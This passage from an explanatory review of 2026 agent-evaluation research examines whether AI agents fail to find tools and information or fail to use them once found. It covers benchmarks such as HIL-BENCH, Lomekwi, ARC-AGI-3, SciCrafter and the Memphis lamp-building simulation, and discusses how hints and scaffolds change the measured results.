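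Shi and colleagues compared SING with an earlier search method, MCP-Zero, on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of multi-step tasks. A language model read each failed run and classified it by the earliest cause of failure. With all 7,471 tools in the library, SING cut the number of failures caused by search returning no suitable tool from 156 to 91. Total failures fell by much less, from 329 to 299, because failures of other kinds, such as filling in a tool's arguments wrongly or misreading its output, rose by 35. More agents were getting far enough to make these mistakes.

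The earlier formula predicts this, since raising *d* raises the success rate only as far as *e* allows. As with the failure counts in *Aegis*, though, the label "retrieval failure" doesn't show whether the agent could have used the right tool. With a smaller library, by contrast, retrieval failures fell from 84 to 64 and total failures from 273 to 252, so nearly all of the improvement in search carried through to the result.

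Shi and colleagues also gave the agent only the right groups of tools, so it didn't have to search. It then passed 65.2% of the tasks, compared with 34.0% when it searched the full library with MCP-Zero and 40.2% with SING. Supplying the right tools therefore removed about half of the failures under MCP-Zero, though some of that gain may come from having fewer irrelevant tools. The agent still failed about a third of the tasks.

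### Does the model register that it needs a tool?

An agent that has a tool but does not call it may have failed to detect that it needed the tool, or may have detected the need without acting on it. Transcripts are a poor guide to which happened. *Hidden states*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, may be a better one.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built tasks ranging from simple sums to arithmetic with trillions, and from the capital of France to facts about invented places. They had each model answer without tools, and labelled a task as needing a tool if the model got it wrong. They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to predict this label from the model's hidden states just before it began to answer. For six models, the probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores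 a random task that needs a tool above a random one that doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5. The probe's predictions were also more accurate than the answers the models wrote when asked to reason about whether they needed a tool.

The paper's title claims more than this. A probe can detect anything in the hidden states that correlates with the label, including the size of the numbers in the question, even if the model doesn't use that information to make decisions. The probe still scored 0.83 or more among tasks of similar difficulty, so it was not just separating easy questions from hard ones. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) alters hidden states and reasoning text to test whether the information in them affects the action. It reports that relevant information can remain available inside a model even when the model acts poorly.

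The experiments by Sun and colleagues are also mostly about the opposite mistake, calling tools needlessly. Their smallest model made 864 tool calls on 750 easy questions. The closest case to an unused tool came when Sun and colleagues told two Llama models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. The models wrote that they would call one but then produced no valid call. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for the smaller model and from 83.1% to 47.9% for the larger. The probe worked well on both models, so their hidden states seem to have represented the need for a tool. But the models may have been unable to write a valid call in this format, which would be an execution problem, and the hidden states don't show whether that was the cause.

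The signal is still useful in practice. Sun and colleagues used the probe's prediction to start the model's answer with a short sentence stating whether it needed a tool. Across the six models, this cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

### Asking a person

Some information is known only to people, so an agent cannot find it in files or with a search tool. If the agent can ask people questions, asking is another tool it can neglect.

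In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or muddled three to five pieces of essential information in each of 300 tasks, half of them in programming and half in database queries. For example, one query asks for the number of "quick" pit stops in motor racing without defining "quick". The agent can use a tool called `ask_human` to question another language model, which plays the role of a person. If the agent asks about a missing or unclear piece of information, the model supplies it. Otherwise, the model replies that the question is irrelevant.

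On the database tasks, four leading models from early 2026 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 86% to 91% of tasks when they had all the information from the start. When they had to ask for it, they succeeded on 5% to 39%. On the programming tasks, the best result fell from 85% to 9%. The high scores with full information suggest that the models could do the work itself.

The scoring makes the fall look steeper, because an agent has to recover every missing piece to pass. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model on the database tasks, recovered 61% of the pieces. If it recovered each piece independently at that rate, it would complete a task with four missing pieces in about 14% of attempts, and at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time. Its actual score was 39%. Missing questions moderately often is therefore enough to explain a very low success rate.

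An agent may fail to ask for missing information because it never encounters the gap, or because it encounters the gap but doesn't act on it. The tool for asking is in its context from the start, but the gap may not be. In a further test, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude the task description and the `ask_human` tool but no access to the database, and the share of missing pieces it recovered fell from 61% to 11%. Most of the gaps become apparent only after the agent looks at the data, so an agent that explores too little has no reason to ask about them.

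In other runs the agent noticed the gap and carried on anyway. Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify the causes of failed runs. In 45% of the failures that the classifier attributed to Claude's alignment with the request, Claude had written that it was stuck and then submitted an answer. OpenAI's models seldom recognized that they were stuck. They tended to adopt a wrong assumption early and work from it with confidence.

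How often agents ask questions depends heavily on the scaffold. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (May 2026) ran the tasks in scaffolds that developers use, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. With default settings the agents rarely asked, in some cases because the scaffold discouraged questions once the work had begun. They then added a second tool for asking, with firm instructions on when to use it. Success in three attempts rose from 7% to 53% for Codex, but only from 3% to 15% for Claude Code. The agents used the added tool far more effectively than the scaffolds' own.

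The two scaffolds also responded to different wording. Codex improved most when the instructions said it must ask or fail. Claude Code responded more when the instructions no longer let it skip questions whose answers it thought were already in the code. An evaluator who tried only one prompt on both could easily conclude that one agent lacked an ability that a different prompt would have brought out. Even with the best instructions, every agent scored well below what it achieved with full information.

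Training can also improve how agents ask questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding useful questions and penalising irrelevant ones. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks. A version trained only on database tasks also improved on programming tasks, and vice versa.

### Encounter or uptake?

On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b saw the planted solution in 81% of runs and interacted with it in 46% of those, or 37% of all runs. If it had seen the solution in every run and interacted with it at the same rate, the overall figure would have risen to about 46%. If it had interacted with the solution every time it saw it, the figure would have been 81%. On AppWorld, nearly all the loss came from agents not acting on solutions they had seen. The loss from unopened skill files is of the same kind, since the files' descriptions were in the agent's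 context from the first step. The retrieval failures in SING are cases where the agent never saw what it needed.

In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of loss in ordinary failures, with nothing planted. They took 30 failed runs by GPT-5-mini from each of two benchmarks and checked whether the information the agent needed was already in its context when it made its mistake. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, the information was missing in 8 runs and present but overlooked in 20. On AppWorld, it was missing in 11 and overlooked in 10. The remaining failures had other causes. In one case of missing information, the agent had to delete a payment card from every app, but it deleted the card from one and never checked the others. With only 30 runs per benchmark, any of these shares could be off by about 15 percentage points.

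Sirdeshmukh and Wetter found the same habit in their tests of unstated requirements. They examined 156 runs in which the agent could have found the information it needed but met only some of the criteria. Failing to look around was one of three common patterns, though they don't report how common each was. In one scenario, a user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague, each using one of the colleague's earbuds. The phone's sound is set to play mostly on the right, so one listener will hardly hear anything unless the agent checks the audio settings. An agent that never opens them has failed at encounter. It couldn't have asked the user, because the test didn't allow questions.

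Whether an agent fails to find something useful or finds it and fails to use it evidently depends on where that thing is, as well as on the agent. AppWorld agents nearly always encountered the planted command because their instructions directed them to the help text that listed it. In the failures that Jiang and colleagues examined on the same benchmark, the missing facts were inside apps and documents that the agent had not been told to open.

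## Can agents find out by trial what an unfamiliar tool does?

An agent that doesn't use a planted solution or open a skill file could at least have read what it was for. Some tools have no description, or one that explains nothing, so an agent can learn what they do only by using them and observing the results. It may never try them, or it may misread the results.

### A vault with an optional machine

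*Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) introduces a text game in which a tool is useful but optional. The agent must open all 9 to 11 locked doors in a vault within a fixed number of actions. Examining a door takes one action and gives the agent a key and a shard. The key fits a random door and is often one the agent already has, and the shard is one of two to four types. Using a key on its door takes another action. An agent can win by examining doors until it has every key, a strategy *Lomekwi* terms grinding.

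Alternatively, the agent can build a machine by combining one particular pair of shard types. The machine produces the key to any door the agent uses it on. The instructions list "combine" among the possible actions but don't mention a machine.

The game names objects with random letters so that agents can't guess from the names what the objects do. Other kinds of names worked badly in trials. When the names were invented words, Claude Opus made up a fantasy game around them, including a "rune-sphere" that resets the vault. When they were random strings such as 5GOSZE6r, it lost track of what it was holding and won none of 40 games.

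Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues split the success rate *S* as follows:

*S* = *C* × *R* × *E* + *G*

*C*, or *curiosity*, is the probability that the agent at some point holds both shards it needs. *R*, or *recognition*, is the probability that it builds the machine if it has held them. *E*, or *efficiency*, is the probability that it wins if it has built the machine, and *G* is the probability that it wins without building one. The identity is exact because an agent must hold both shards before it can build the machine, so *C* × *R* × *E* is the probability that it builds the machine and wins. This is the earlier two-factor formula with *d* split into *C* and *R*.

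The factors measure less than their names suggest. *R* records only whether the agent built the machine, so an agent that tries two of the six possible pairs and gives up counts the same as one that never considers combining anything.

Over 180 games per model, larger models generally won more often, and *C* and *E* mostly rose with size too, but *R* fell. Claude Opus 4.8 built the machine less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Qwen3.5 27B built it less often than the 4B model from the same family. (The number gives the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training.)

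Building was the better strategy for an agent that knew about the machine. With ten doors, grinding takes about 39 actions on average, and a grinding agent has an 81% chance of winning within the budget of 47. With four shard types, building takes at most about 32 actions on average. But the agent did not know there was a machine, so experimenting risked wasting actions it could have used for grinding. With two shard types there is one pair to try, and one wasted action lowers a grinding agent's chance of winning only from 81% to 79%. With four types there are six pairs, and trying them all without success would lower it to 66%.

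### Unlabelled tools and long division

In a second environment, Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues removed the gathering and building. The agent has to do long division on a number with 8 to 16 digits, and it has between 4 and 20 tools with names like `tool_k`. All have the same description, which says that calling them may or may not help. One returns the answer immediately, and the others return "no result". None takes any input, so the agent only has to call them in turn to find the one that works.

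To get more data from each run, Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues made every tool return "no result". They then scored the run once for each tool, treating that tool as the one that worked and counting it as found if the agent had called it before answering. The discovery rate is therefore essentially the share of the tools that the agent tried. The results for the Qwen3.5 family are below.

| | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
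|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per run | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Found the working tool | 29% | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Found it when told that one tool works | 42% | 28% | 24% | 60% |

Overall success instead rose from 46% for the 2B model to 88% for the 27B model. The 27B model solved 157 of 180 problems by hand, compared with 35 for the 2B model. In one run, the 2B model began by planning to try all the tools, since it did not know which would work. In a typical run, the 27B model wrote "Let me work this out directly" and did the division.

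### Was it sensible not to search?

The answer is probably yes for the 27B model. It had no particular reason to expect that a tool would help, it was instructed to use its budget efficiently, and it could already solve 87% of the problems, so searching could have helped only with the other 13%.

The 27B model also had far fewer discovery failures than the 2B model (about 12% of cases, compared with 54%), even though it searched less. An agent that found the working tool received the answer, so nearly all failures were cases in which the agent had not found it. A low discovery rate is a problem only when the agent has no other way to succeed.

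The hint in the last row of the table supports this reading. It made searching worthwhile without revealing which tool worked, so the agent still had to search. With the hint, the 27B model went from 0.2 tool calls per run to 5.6, so it could evidently search all along but had not been doing so. However, searching reduced the number of problems it solved by hand from 157 to 119.

The same explanation doesn't fit Qwen3 32B, a model from an older family. It solved none of its 180 problems by hand, yet it found the working tool in only 6% of cases. When told that one of the tools worked, but not which one, it found the working tool in 85% of cases. Its failures without the hint were clearly discovery failures.

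Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues suggest that such models are overconfident and attempt problems unaided that they need a tool to solve. Their evidence is how often the models called tools and what the models wrote in a few representative runs. Nobody measured or altered the models' confidence. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues propose doing so by having a model estimate its chance of solving the problem unaided before it chooses whether to call a tool.

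The relation between size and exploration is also less regular in the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families than in Qwen3.5. In Qwen2.5, discovery peaked at 72% for the 3B model and was about 15% for the 14B and 32B models. In Qwen3, it peaked at 93% for the 8B model. The largest model was among the least exploratory in all three families, but the smallest was not always the most exploratory.

The Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models also ran with extended reasoning off. Engländer and colleagues found that agents were more likely to open planted solutions when they reasoned more, so these models might well try more tools with reasoning on.

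### Doors that open and switches that don't flip

In the vault and the division task, an agent could succeed without experimenting. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (Guruprasad, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses mazes in which the agent has to experiment to get past some obstacles. The agent sees the maze from above and has to reach a goal tile. It can turn, move forward, pick something up, "toggle", or declare itself done. The instructions list these actions but do not explain any of the objects in the maze.

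Some mazes contain keys and doors, and others contain switches and gates. A door opens if the agent has the matching key and toggles from the square next to the door. A switch looks like a circle on a tile, and its gate opens if the agent stands on the circle and toggles. Both mechanisms need one toggle in the right place, but keys and doors are familiar from a model's training data. Each key also has the same colour as its door, while nothing in the picture links a circle to its distant gate.

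Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6-27B each attempted 50 mazes, and 6 of the 150 attempts succeeded. They opened 15 doors and flipped 2 switches. None of the 105 attempts at mazes with a switch succeeded, although the agent stood on a working switch in 38 of them.

The agents rarely experimented with toggling. They toggled 132 times in 150 attempts, and 115 of those toggles had no effect. The program stopped 139 of the attempts before they ran out of steps, in most cases because the agent had gone 30 steps without changing its position, its inventory or any part of the maze.

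Guruprasad and colleagues attribute the gap between doors and switches to agents failing to discover what switches do. They argue that the agents' results on doors show that their perception, navigation and execution are good enough. They also checked whether switch mazes were hard only because they were long. Among mazes that need 45 actions or fewer, after allowing for differences between models, the number of gates explained about 26% of the variation in how far agents got, and the length of the shortest solution explained about 1%.

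### The switch or the picture?

The 38 attempts in which an agent stood on a working switch are the best evidence for this attribution, but they are only about a third of the 105. In the other 67, the agent never reached a working switch, so we can't tell whether it would have known what to do with one. Even in the 38, the program recorded the agent's position, and an agent that misread the picture might not have known it was standing on anything.

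There is good reason to suspect that the agents misread the pictures. Before the main evaluation, Guruprasad and colleagues tried different ways of presenting the task on 15 other mazes, with 45 attempts for each version. Agents succeeded in 27 attempts with the standard version, which included both a picture and a text description of the current state, but in only 5 without the text description. The main evaluation also left out the description because Guruprasad and colleagues wanted agents to infer the effects of their actions by comparing successive frames.

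Claude's failed attempts suggest the same thing. In the last 30 actions of a failed attempt, it drove forward into a wall 91% of the time. It also reasoned less after a move that changed nothing than after one that made progress, with a median of 234 tokens versus 579. Claude may have failed to learn from the feedback, but it may just as easily have failed to notice it.

The same Claude model had trouble with raw images in another set of puzzles. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave models a grid puzzle either as a board made of text characters or as a raw 64-by-64 grid of pixels. Without the text board, Opus 4.8's score fell from 22.8 to about 11. The newer Opus 5 scored about 30 either way, so not all models have this weakness.

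Explaining the mechanisms should fix a discovery failure, but in the version of the maze task that explained them, agents succeeded in 25 of 45 attempts, compared with 27 without the explanation. This is only weak evidence against attributing the failures to discovery. With 45 attempts per version, a difference of two is well within chance, and the test could easily have missed a real benefit of several solves. Guruprasad and colleagues do not break these results down by mechanism, so results on the other mazes could hide any gain on those with switches. The agents in this version also had the text description and a worked example of a completed maze.

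Guruprasad and colleagues did not test agents with the explanation but without the text description on the 50 mazes of the main evaluation. If agents that know what a circle does start flipping switches, they had failed at discovery, but if they still stand on the circles and do nothing, the cause is something else, most likely perception. Guruprasad and colleagues plan to rebuild the mazes in text, which would test perception directly. They also acknowledge that their conclusion rests on a single unfamiliar mechanism, so the way they draw switches could be the cause.

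### Games with no instructions at all

A player in the mazes at least knows the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of 135 small games of the same name, whose designers withhold the goal as well. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to five keys, an undo and sometimes a click. The prompt for AI systems begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and explains only how to reply. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player should have learned.

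The ARC Prize Foundation tried each ARC-AGI-3 game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two completed every level. According to the foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the participants received the same information as the AI systems.

A player's score on a level is the square of the ratio of the human baseline's action count to the player's, capped slightly above 100%. An agent that takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 scores 1%. A low score can therefore mean that the agent learned nothing or that it explored too much.

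At ARC-AGI-3's launch in March 2026, the leading models scored 0.5% or less. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs by two models from that period. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a correct strategy, and people checked the findings. A lack of experiments was not the most common problem. In one game, Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined these facts to work out that the player should rotate the container and then pour to copy a target pattern. In another game, it passed the first level with a wrong theory of what clicking did, and kept using that theory on the second level, where it no longer worked.

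The strongest models have since nearly solved the games. In November 2026, ARC Prize's results table listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. These models can find out by trial what an unfamiliar control does, at least in small games with fixed rules. They don't need many trials either. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

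Part of the improvement came from changes to the scaffold. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) pointed out that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew long, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at each turn. When the scaffold kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of dropping them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. GPT-6 Astra's best score on a harder, unpublished set rose from 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard scaffold to 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning. The near-perfect scores in the November table probably also come from a scaffold that preserves reasoning, since GPT-6's entry there is 99.95%.

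Much of the apparent failure to discover rules was therefore a failure to retain them. GPT-4.1 had a similar problem on the grid maps described earlier, where it explored much better with a running summary of what it had already seen.

The relationship between model size and exploration also looks very different on ARC-AGI-3 than on the division task. Among Anthropic's recent models, the small Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82%, the mid-sized Sonnet 5.5 72.44% and the top model, Fable 5.2, 97.72%. A likely reason is that these games have no familiar method, like dividing by hand, for a capable model to fall back on, so it has to experiment, and it learns better from the results than a weaker model does. That would fit the explanation Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues give for their larger models, though the Claude models differ in much more than size.

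### What if someone supplies the rules?

ARC Prize's analyses of these scores do not include a run in which a model had the rules of a game. The nearest comparison is in the foundation's technical report, for which researchers wrote scaffolds with strategies for three of the public games, then tried them on the others. With one scaffold, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. The foundation concludes that perception did not limit the models. The result on the first game supports that, but Opus could have failed the second for many reasons.

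Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026), in *DiG-bench*, wrote 70 games whose whole display is a short string of text, so visual perception hardly matters. Each game has hidden rules, such as that lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Many include a sandbox where the player can experiment without using up steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70 games unaided. When the researchers gave it a short statement of each game's rules and winning condition, with no advice on strategy, it won 69 and almost stopped using the sandbox.

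There was no control prompt, but extra text alone seems unlikely to explain 51 more wins. Gemini could evidently plan and carry out solutions to nearly all of these games once it knew how they worked, so most of its losses were discovery failures, although working out a rule from experiments also takes skill.

Battleday and colleagues also rewrote five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games as text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official benchmark, cleared every level of all five without being told the rules. This suggests that much of the originals' difficulty for Gemini was visual and spatial, contrary to the foundation's conclusion. The comparison is rough, because the public games are easier than those used for the official score and the text versions lost some of the spatial logic.

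Ning and colleagues used a better control in their study of puzzles where the player draws a path across a grid under hidden rules about which paths count. They gave models either the true rules or, as the control, general advice of the same length on how to observe and test ideas. Each model played eight games five times, with extended reasoning off.

| | Score with general advice | Score with the rules | Games cleared with general advice | Games cleared with the rules |
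|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.6 | 97.8 | 34 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.1 | 10.1 | 6 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

Opus 5 scored 34 points higher when given the rules, mostly because it used fewer actions. The scoring is much like that of ARC-AGI-3, so every action a model uses to find out the rules lowers its score. Opus 5 already cleared most of the games without the rules, and having them led to only six more complete runs.

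Qwen3.8-27B gained almost nothing from being given the rules. It still could not find paths that satisfied them, so most of its failures here were not discovery failures. Part of the difficulty seems to have been searching for a path without running code. On a separate set of 17 games, with reasoning on and the rules not stated, its score rose from 6.4 to 26.6 in a scaffold that let it write and run code. When Ning and colleagues counted only the levels where the model had produced the winning moves without code, the score was 5.9.

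## How much of a failure does a hint remove?

The hints for the DiG-bench games and the path puzzles stated the rules. An evaluator can reveal much less or much more, and what a hinted success means depends on how much of the work the agent still had to do.

### Five kinds of hint

Minecraft is a video game in which players build things from blocks, including circuits. Suppose an agent has to connect 32 lamps to a button so that one press lights them all at almost the same moment. A powder called redstone dust carries the signal, which starts at strength 15 and loses one unit with every block it travels. A block called a repeater restores the signal to full strength, but it works in only one direction and adds a short delay, so a lamp behind a repeater comes on later than one without. An agent that doesn't know all this could receive any of these hints:

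1. *That a route exists.* "The blocks you have are enough to light all 32 lamps."
2. *What to find out.* "Find out what happens to a signal as it travels."
3. *Where to look.* "Experiment with repeaters."
4. *Which method to use.* "Put a repeater on every branch, at the same distance from the button."
5. *The worked solution.* A list of every block and its position.

After the first hint, the agent still has to learn about fading signals and repeaters, design a circuit and build it. After the fifth, it only has to place the blocks. Success after the fourth shows that the agent can turn a one-sentence description into a working circuit, but not that it would ever have found out what a repeater does. (Whether it had the building skill before the hint is a further question.)

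An agent that reads a more detailed hint, such as "experiment with repeaters", can also infer that the task has a solution and that experimenting is worth the effort. Knowing this can have a large effect by itself. In the long-division task, Qwen3.5 27B hardly tried the tools until it learned that one of them worked. When a more detailed hint raises a score, some of the gain may therefore come from the agent learning that searching is worthwhile.

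### Knowing what to investigate

The lamp task is one of 25 in SciCrafter, a benchmark that Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* The tasks fall into five types. In some, all the lamps must come on together, and in others they must come on in a set sequence or stay lit for a set time. Each type has five levels, with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 lamps. Agents run in Claude Code, work through the levels in order and carry their experience forward. They can press the button and watch the result up to 50 times per task. The game reports what each block did, but not whether the circuit passed the test.

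Zhou and colleagues wrote short hints, such as "signal strength decay", to show an agent what to investigate without giving the answer. They also built a sub-agent that runs experiments to answer the main agent's questions, such as how long a button stays pressed. The sub-agent states a hypothesis, tests it under controlled conditions, repeats each experiment three times, and writes the finding in a shared notebook. Its button presses count toward the same limit of 50.

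Each model attempted every task eight times under each condition, for 200 attempts per condition. The success rates, in per cent, were as follows.

| | No help | Hints | Sub-agent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.0 | 52.5 | 35.0 | 64.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5 | 51.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.0 | 46.0 | 36.0 | 59.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23.0 | 45.5 | 33.5 | 53.0 |
| Grok 4 | 22.5 | 42.5 | 33.5 | 56.5 |
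| Qwen3-235B | 18.5 | 42.5 | 25.5 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 14.0 | 29.0 | 30.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.5 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 46.5 |

Hints alone raised success by 15 to 27 points, removing 17% to 36% of each model's failures. Adding the sub-agent to the hints raised success by another 7.5 to 14 points. Taken alone, the smallest of these further gains could easily be due to chance, but all eight models improved.

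Zhou and colleagues conclude that for the strongest models, the difficulty is starting to shift from solving problems to asking the right questions. The table supports this only in relative terms. Hints added about as much for Gemini (26.5 points) as for Qwen3-32B (27 points), the weakest model without help. But with both aids, 36% of Gemini's attempts still failed, compared with 53.5% of Qwen3-32B's.

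Some of the hints also reveal more than what to investigate. For the tasks where all the lamps must light together, the hint at the 8-lamp level is "nested hub fanout", which names the layout to build, and the hint at the 64-lamp level is "repeater signal regeneration", which nearly explains what a repeater does. Both are closer to the fourth kind of hint than the second.

Zhou and colleagues point out that a hint may also signal that exploration is needed, and that the sub-agent may help partly by encouraging experiments. One control would be to tell agents that they need to learn something about redstone by experiment, without saying what. None of the four conditions in the table does this, so encouragement to experiment could account for much of the 26.5 points for Gemini.

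### Does the order of the aids matter?

Zhou and colleagues divide up the failures by counting the gain from the hints first and then crediting the sub-agent with any further gain. They could equally have started with the sub-agent, but the order makes little difference for Gemini. The hints add 26.5 points and the sub-agent then adds 11.5 in the original order, compared with 9 for the sub-agent and then 29 for the hints in the reverse order. Reversing the order changes the gain from hints by at most 6 points for any model.

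The order in which the aids are added matters more when agents start each task from scratch, without experience from easier levels. GPT-5.2 then succeeded in 22.0% of attempts without help, 40.5% with hints, 33.5% with the sub-agent and 63.0% with both. The sub-agent adds 11.5 percentage points without hints and 22.5 with them. The separate gains from hints and the sub-agent add up to 30 points, but the joint gain is 41, so 11 points appear only when the agent has both. This makes sense, because an experimenter is more useful to an agent that knows what to ask. Since the gain from each aid depends on the order, there is no single correct answer to how many of GPT-5.2's failures came from not knowing what to investigate.

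### What the remaining 36 points contain

Gemini still failed 36% of its attempts with both aids. Zhou and colleagues attribute these failures to "knowledge application", meaning abilities such as spatial reasoning and writing code. They didn't measure these abilities separately, so the label covers any failure the two aids didn't fix.

The 64-lamp tasks account for 20 of the remaining 36 points, because they make up a fifth of the benchmark and Gemini never solved one under any condition. On the other 20 tasks, its success rate rose from 32.5% without help to 80% with both aids. Information and a better way of experimenting could therefore remove most of its failures on circuits of up to 32 lamps.

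The failures that remain after a hint may also come partly from missing knowledge. In one failed 32-lamp circuit, the agent had placed repeaters backwards, which cut off 24 of the lamps. Zhou and colleagues treat this kind of mistake as a failure to apply knowledge. But they also expect agents to discover that repeaters work in only one direction, and the finished circuit doesn't show whether the agent knew this.

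### Two lamps in Cairo

Hints had a larger effect in a task based on an attempt at real work. *Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) describes the attempt, in which GPT-6.1 Sol managed two people in Cairo over chat in October 2026. Sol had five shifts and 7,000 Egyptian pounds to get as many USB desk lamps as possible built from components, and it finished with two.

Sol had a workable design by the third shift. A technician next to the parts shop joined a small LED module, a socket and a USB cable for 50 pounds, and the light sat on a folding phone stand that cost 180 pounds. The shop that sold the stand had five, but Sol bought one and never got another. It then spent 600 pounds to have six more lights wired on the other side of the city, plus 865 pounds on rides. The second lamp stood on a piece of folded card. In the terms used here, Sol had encountered the other four stands but did not take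 them up.

Ahmed and Khalil then turned the first two shifts into a repeatable simulation, also called Memphis. A separate instance of Sol plays the workers, the shops and the rest of the city. It works from a file that records what the real workers saw, with plausible values for what they did not see. Setbacks such as empty shelves are meant to occur at the rates observed in Cairo. The score is the number of working lamps that reach the client by the deadline.

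The hint is a page of notes that a previous manager might have left. It names the streets where shops sell electronics, explains which parts to combine, and recommends leaving them with an electrician on the first day. This covers the third and fourth kinds of hint. The notes also list earlier managers' mistakes, such as rejecting stands because they looked expensive at 150 to 220 pounds. They do not include a full plan, though Ahmed and Khalil have one that delivers nine lamps.

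With the hint, Sol's average rose from 1.0 lamp to 9.2, and Sol did better in all five versions of the city that Ahmed and Khalil tried. Claude Opus 5.5, which attempted each version three times with the hint and three times without, improved from 2.2 lamps to 4.6.

### What the notes fixed

Without the notes, Sol repeated its mistakes from Cairo. In one trial it turned down five folding stands in the first fifteen minutes, then had the workers strap lights to water bottles, which left them too low to light a page. The hinted trials show that Sol could have used the stands, so this is a discovery failure. In another trial Sol found the right parts and the technician but ordered the wiring on the last afternoon, and at the deadline its two finished lamps were two minutes from the client's door. This is an execution failure, because Sol had found a workable route but mistimed it. The notes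 also include a warning against this mistake, so the gain of 8.2 lamps doesn't measure discovery alone.

Opus gained less than a third as much as Sol. Across the trials with and without the notes, it fell short of nine lamps in 27, and in 22 of those the limit was the number of stands it had bought. The notes say that stands are scarce, but not where to find more. Opus usually bought every tall stand in two or three districts and never sent anyone to the others. In one trial with the notes, a worker offered to search a district where two shops sold tall stands, but Opus declined.

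The notes also did not prevent careless work. In another hinted trial, Opus dropped its own rule of lighting a sample first and had the workers build 13 lamps around an LED board whose voltage it had guessed. None of the lamps counted. Opus delivered nothing in 6 of its 15 hinted trials, compared with 7 of its 15 unhinted ones. Across the three rounds of trials, its gain from the hints ranged from none in the first to 4.6 lamps in the second.

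Ahmed and Khalil wrote the notes around Sol's mistakes, revised them twice while testing Sol, and ran the two models in different scaffolds. They warn that any of this could explain the gap between the hinted scores, so the gap doesn't show that Opus has less of the underlying skill. Opus might have gained far more from a list of the districts that sold stands. A hint can only remove the failures its author anticipated, so an evaluator who develops a hint on one model may underestimate what another could do with suitable advice.

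The simulation also makes the recommended plan somewhat too easy. In Cairo, technicians or shops missed 3 of 5 promised times, while the simulated technicians who did the wiring for Sol kept all 20. Ahmed and Khalil estimate that delays of about two hours on collection day would leave each hinted trial with 1.2 to 2.3 fewer lamps. Sol would still be far above its unhinted average. But they have no evidence that simulation scores predict how well an agent would manage real workers.

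### The right idea, badly carried out

Hints have helped much less when agents attempt machine-learning research. For *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five prize-winning or highlighted papers from 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code, leaving the data, the scoring scripts and the older methods the paper improved on. The agent has to devise a method that beats the older ones. An agent running GPT-5 did so in only 1 of 15 runs.

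The hint briefly described the missing method's central idea, without code or settings, so it is a hint of the fourth kind. The scores below are fractions of the score the paper's own method achieved, so a score of 1 matches the paper. Garikaparthi and colleagues report three runs per task without the hint and one with it.

| Research task | Average of three runs without the hint | Best of three | Run with the hint |
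|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new classes without forgetting old ones | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Processing text about materials | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Matching images with text | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Explaining predictions about time series | 0.64 | 1.07 | No valid result |
| Generating practice data for reinforcement learning | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.02 |

If the missing result counts as zero, the average was 0.53 with the hint and 0.39 without it. Agents with the hint also completed 56.2% of the sub-tasks, compared with 26.5% for those without it. But no hinted run matched the paper whose idea it was given, and only the run on materials text clearly beat the best unhinted run. Each task had only one hinted run, and the unhinted runs ranged from failure to near-success, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

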